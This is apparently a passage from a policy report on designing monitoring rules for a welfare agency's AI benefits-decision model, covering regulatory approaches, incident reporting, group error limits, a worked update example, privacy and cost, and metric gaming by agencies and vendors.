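These findings show what experts worry about, but not how often monitoring fails. The study focuses on generative AI, though many of the problems also affect simpler prediction models. It leaves open who should monitor what, when, why and how. For example, experts have not settled how often to monitor, how to avoid burdening users, or how much of the work people should check themselves. These questions are easier to answer for one benefits model than for AI in general.

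### Rules about methods, results or management

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule by the stage at which they intervene. A rule can prescribe a company's methods, results, or planning. For the benefits model, a method rule could require a particular statistical test for drift. A results rule could limit wrongful refusals to 15%. A management rule could require the agency to identify risks, choose its own measures and limits, and keep records.

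Prescribed methods work best when companies are similar and the regulator knows which method works. They are easy to check, but a company can use the required test and still run a harmful system. AI methods also change quickly. According to one paper cited by Rao and colleagues, today's standards are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Rapid change is a weaker reason to avoid requiring basic tasks, such as recording the version number with each decision, because these will remain useful whatever kind of model the agency buys.

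A results rule gives the agency freedom over methods and protects claimants more directly, but someone must be able to measure the result. If the agency never reviews refused claims, it won't know how many eligible people it turned away. It may also meet the limit without treating claimants better, for example by delaying difficult claims. Random reviews and a careful definition of refusal can reduce these problems for benefits, where the correct decision can usually be determined. They would not help much with catastrophes, which are too rare to measure.

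Coglianese and Lazer recommend management rules when companies differ widely and results are hard to measure. Coglianese and Crum apply this argument to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They think AI tools and uses vary too much for fixed guardrails, and they compare management rules to a leash, which allows some exploration under human supervision.

A company may write an impressive plan with weak limits, though evidence from environmental law is encouraging. Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) found that toxic releases fell more at factories in US states that required pollution-prevention planning than at factories elsewhere. But US factories also had to report their releases publicly, so outsiders could see whether the plans were working. Outsiders can't check an AI monitoring plan this way unless the company must also publish results.

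A monitoring rule can combine the three designs by prescribing records, limiting measurable results, and requiring a management process for other risks. The European draft on risk management is mostly a management rule, so a sector regulator would have to add the limits.

### Licensed private regulators

Even a well-designed rule needs skilled people to enforce it, and governments struggle to pay for them. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues note in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in the AI company Anthropic.

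In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the required outcomes, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The private regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods. For the benefits model, the government could set the 15% limit and let private regulators decide how to test whether the model exceeds it.

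AI companies may choose the most lenient private regulator. A similar problem arose before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid for the ratings, and credit rating agencies gave high ratings to many risky securities. Hadfield and Clark would address this by having governments supervise the private regulators, with the power to revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

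This would work only if the government collected its own evidence. It could randomly choose a few of each private regulator's clients, have independent caseworkers review several hundred claims at each, and compare the results with the regulator's own reports. This should cost less than supervising every benefits model. But when a harm is rare, a lenient regulator could go years without a recorded case, so the government would also have to examine the regulator's methods.

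### Shared incident reports

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Gailmard and colleagues propose a government system for collecting reports of harm from AI, like those for medicines and transport. Its designers would have to settle six matters:

- which events people must or may report
- what information they provide, and how
- who must or may report
- the deadlines
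- who receives the information and how they use it
- the penalties for not reporting, and the protections for those who do

If the duty to report is too broad or vague, companies may avoid it or flood the system with poor reports. Gailmard and colleagues therefore suggest requiring reports at first only for narrowly defined, severe events. Companies and users could report less serious harm voluntarily.

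Databases of AI incidents use different criteria, which makes their reports hard to combine. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, published in 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident. Only some are mandatory, so that countries can adapt the framework. The international standards bodies are also drafting a standard, ISO/IEC 25870, on the data an incident report should contain. Common criteria may be too general to explain a medical or financial failure, but each sector could add its own.

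Regulators would still not be able to tell from a common form how often a system fails. If a regulator receives 40 reports about a benefits model that made a million decisions and 10 about another that made 100,000, the second has the higher rate of reports (10 per 100,000 decisions, compared with 4). The form should therefore include a field for how often people use the system, or the regulator should obtain this figure separately.

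Many claimants, like rejected job applicants, will never report an error because they don't know that a model made one. A shared database can reveal new kinds of failure and warn other users, but it cannot replace regular measurement.

### An illustrative rule for the benefits model

Suppose the welfare agency receives 20,000 claims a month, of which 12,000 come from eligible people. When the agency tested the first version on its own claims before using it, the version wrongly refused 10% of eligible people and wrongly approved 10% of ineligible ones. A monitoring rule could contain the following provisions. The last column shows whether each could apply to every sector.

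| Provision | Content for this model | Common or local |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | The first version's error rates, which updates do not reset | Common duty, local figures |
| Measures | Share of eligible people the model refuses or leaves unpaid after 30 days; share of ineligible people it approves | Local |
| Groups | Five groups, including disabled people and people who use an interpreter | Local |
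| Limits before release | At most 75 wrongful refusals among 600 eligible people in each group; wrongful approvals no higher than 12% overall | Local |
| Limit in use | At most 23 wrongful refusals among 150 eligible people in each group | Local |
| Frequency | A test before each monthly release and a check of live results every quarter | Local |
| Permitted changes | Monthly retraining on the same kinds of data; new data sources, model types or cut-offs need approval | Common duty, local list |
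| Data access | The vendor receives the review results, and the regulator can inspect logs and run its own tests | Common |
| Reporting | Results every quarter; a breach of the limit in use within 15 days, on a common form with the version number | Common form, local deadlines |
| Suspension | A named agency official or the regulator can stop the model from refusing claims | Common |

To establish ground truth, caseworkers decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's answer, and their decision determines the claimant's outcome. Each month the agency reviews enough claims to find 50 eligible people in each group, which takes about 83 claims per group if 60% of claimants are eligible. The vendor must not train the model on these claims. After a year the agency has 600 eligible cases per group for testing new versions of the model, and from then on it replaces the oldest 50 each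 month.

The limit of 75 allows for chance variation. A version that would wrongly refuse 15% of a group has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. A version that stays at the 10% baseline has about a 98% chance of passing for one group, and about a 90% chance of passing for all five groups if their results are independent.

The quarterly check covers changes that the pre-release test can miss, such as a sudden change in the kinds of people who apply. If wrongful refusals in a group remain at 10%, the chance of a false alarm for that group is about 1.5% each quarter. With five groups, the agency should expect about one false alarm every three years.

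The 15% ceiling is a political choice, and even at the baseline, 1,200 eligible people are wrongly refused each month. Before adopting the limit, the agency should measure how often its caseworkers make the same mistake, and lawmakers should decide whether claimants can get errors corrected quickly enough.

### An update that helps most claimants

In March the vendor retrains the model. Of the 12,000 eligible people who apply each month, 300 use an interpreter. The new version has learned to treat late documents as a sign that someone is ineligible, but translated documents often arrive late. If the agency released it, the expected monthly results would be:

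| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals of people who use an interpreter | 30 of 300 (10%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Wrongful refusals of other eligible people | 1,170 of 11,700 (10%) | 936 of 11,700 (8%) |
| Wrongful approvals | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 640 of 8,000 (8%) |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 91.8% |

In the test before release, the new version wrongly refuses about 120 of the 600 eligible people who used an interpreter. The limit is 75, so the agency keeps the current version, though a rule based only on overall accuracy would have allowed the update. The vendor records the failure and looks for the cause.

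If the agency had skipped this test, the quarterly check would have had about a 91% chance of detecting the problem. By then, the new version would have wrongly refused about 90 more interpreter users than the old one (3 × 30). Because the log records which version decided each claim, the agency could find and review those refusals.

The update would prevent 234 wrongful refusals a month among other claimants and add 30 among people who use an interpreter, which is a serious argument against blocking it. A rule that protects every group separately can leave more people worse off in total.

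The agency may not have to choose between the two groups. It could ask the regulator to approve the new version on condition that a caseworker decides every claim from an interpreter user that the model would refuse. If the model wrongly approves 8% of ineligible interpreter users too, caseworkers would decide about 244 claims a month, from the 60 eligible people and 184 of the 200 ineligible ones. An agency that handles 20,000 claims could manage this. The caseworkers should decide without seeing the model's answer, because they may just agree with it if they see it. If the agency could not afford these reviews, it would have to decide openly how much worse it may treat one group to help the others.

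### What different sectors can share

Every sector can use the same format for version numbers, change records and incident forms because these describe what happened, not whether it was acceptable. A vendor that sells to welfare agencies and banks could keep one kind of record for both. Regulators could also connect incidents in the two sectors that came from a fault in the same underlying model.

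Every sector can also share a duty to respond to alarms. Each plan would name the person who must act, set a deadline for acting and specify what happens in the meantime. The right response depends on the use. A trading firm can stop sending orders, but a welfare agency that stopped handling claims could leave people without money for rent. The illustrative rule therefore suspends only the model's power to refuse claims. The model can keep approving claims while staff decide the rest.

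Measures and limits have to be set for each use because similar numbers can mean different things. The impact ratio from New York City's hiring audits could suggest discrimination in benefits decisions only because a larger share of one group is eligible. An agency might accept a 15% error limit for claims that people can appeal, but the same limit could be indefensible for emergency calls.

Companies in regulated sectors may object that common records would duplicate what they already keep. Article 72 of the EU AI Act lets providers build AI monitoring into a monitoring system that another EU law already requires. A common rule could likewise accept any existing record that contains the necessary information.

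### Privacy, cost and gaming

Measuring errors by group requires information about claimants' disabilities, language or ethnic origin. Even logs without names can identify people, because the time and details of a claim may match only one person. The agency could send the decisions to a separate statistics office, which would hold the group data and return only the number of errors in each group. The agency should not publish very small numbers, because if an area has only one disabled claimant, the error count would reveal whether the model had wrongly refused that person.

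The reviews also cost money. With five separate groups, caseworkers would decide about 415 claims a month without the model. At half an hour each, this would take about 208 hours, more than one full-time job. A large agency can probably afford this, but a small town with 500 claims a month would have to review most of them by hand.

The EU has simplified some documentation duties for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Reducing paperwork is easier to justify than allowing more errors, since a wrongful refusal does the same harm whatever the size of the vendor. Forty small towns that use the same version could pool their reviews and have as many claims as the large agency. Each town should also track its own refusal rate for each group, which it can do without knowing which refusals were correct. This could reveal a local fault that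 doesn't show up in the pooled results.

Some groups will remain too small to provide enough cases quickly. If only 20 eligible people a month used an interpreter, collecting 600 cases would take two and a half years, even if the agency reviewed every claim from the group. Until it had enough evidence, the agency could let the model approve these people's claims but leave all refusals to caseworkers.

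A company that must meet a numerical limit may also improve the number without improving the service. Participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem, known as Goodhart's law. For example, the agency could mark half of the 60 wrongful refusals among interpreter users as "incomplete" instead of "refused". The reported rate would fall from 20% to 10%, although just as many people would go without benefits. The illustrative rule prevents this by counting eligible people who remain unpaid after 30 days.

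The agency could still pay people on day 29, or the vendor could tune the model to the five groups and neglect everyone else. A regulator can make this harder by occasionally testing a group or measure it has not announced. A vendor may object that it cannot prepare for a secret test, so a poor result should lead first to an investigation, and to a fine only if the vendor broke a published rule.

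### Revising the rule

The rule will need updates. If parliament raises the income limit for housing benefit, some people who were ineligible will become eligible. A model trained on the old law will wrongly refuse them, and the test cases will contain outdated answers. Caseworkers would have to correct those answers, and the agency would have to run the first version of the model on the corrected cases to calculate a new baseline. In the meantime, staff should make the decision whenever the proposed outcome is to refuse someone whose income lies between the old and new limits.

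Other revisions are more open to abuse. A vendor that fails a test may argue that the limit is too strict, and may sometimes be right. To protect claimants, the regulator could prohibit applying a new limit to a version that has already failed the old one. It could also calculate both the old and new measures for several months, so that a change of definition is not mistaken for an improvement.

In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided that some delayed AI standards could skip the final vote if the first round of comments produced a positive result. The committee would address those comments in the next version. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. It gives companies guidance sooner, but they may have to follow a standard before its known faults are corrected.

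There is also a dispute about who takes part in writing the standards. The Commission was asked about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee, and a complaint to the European Ombudsman followed. Standards need engineers, but setting a limit on how many eligible people a model may wrongly refuse also requires knowing how a refusal affects a family. For the benefits rule, the agency could publish each proposed limit with the number of people it would affect, and ask claimants' groups to comment before the regulator decides.
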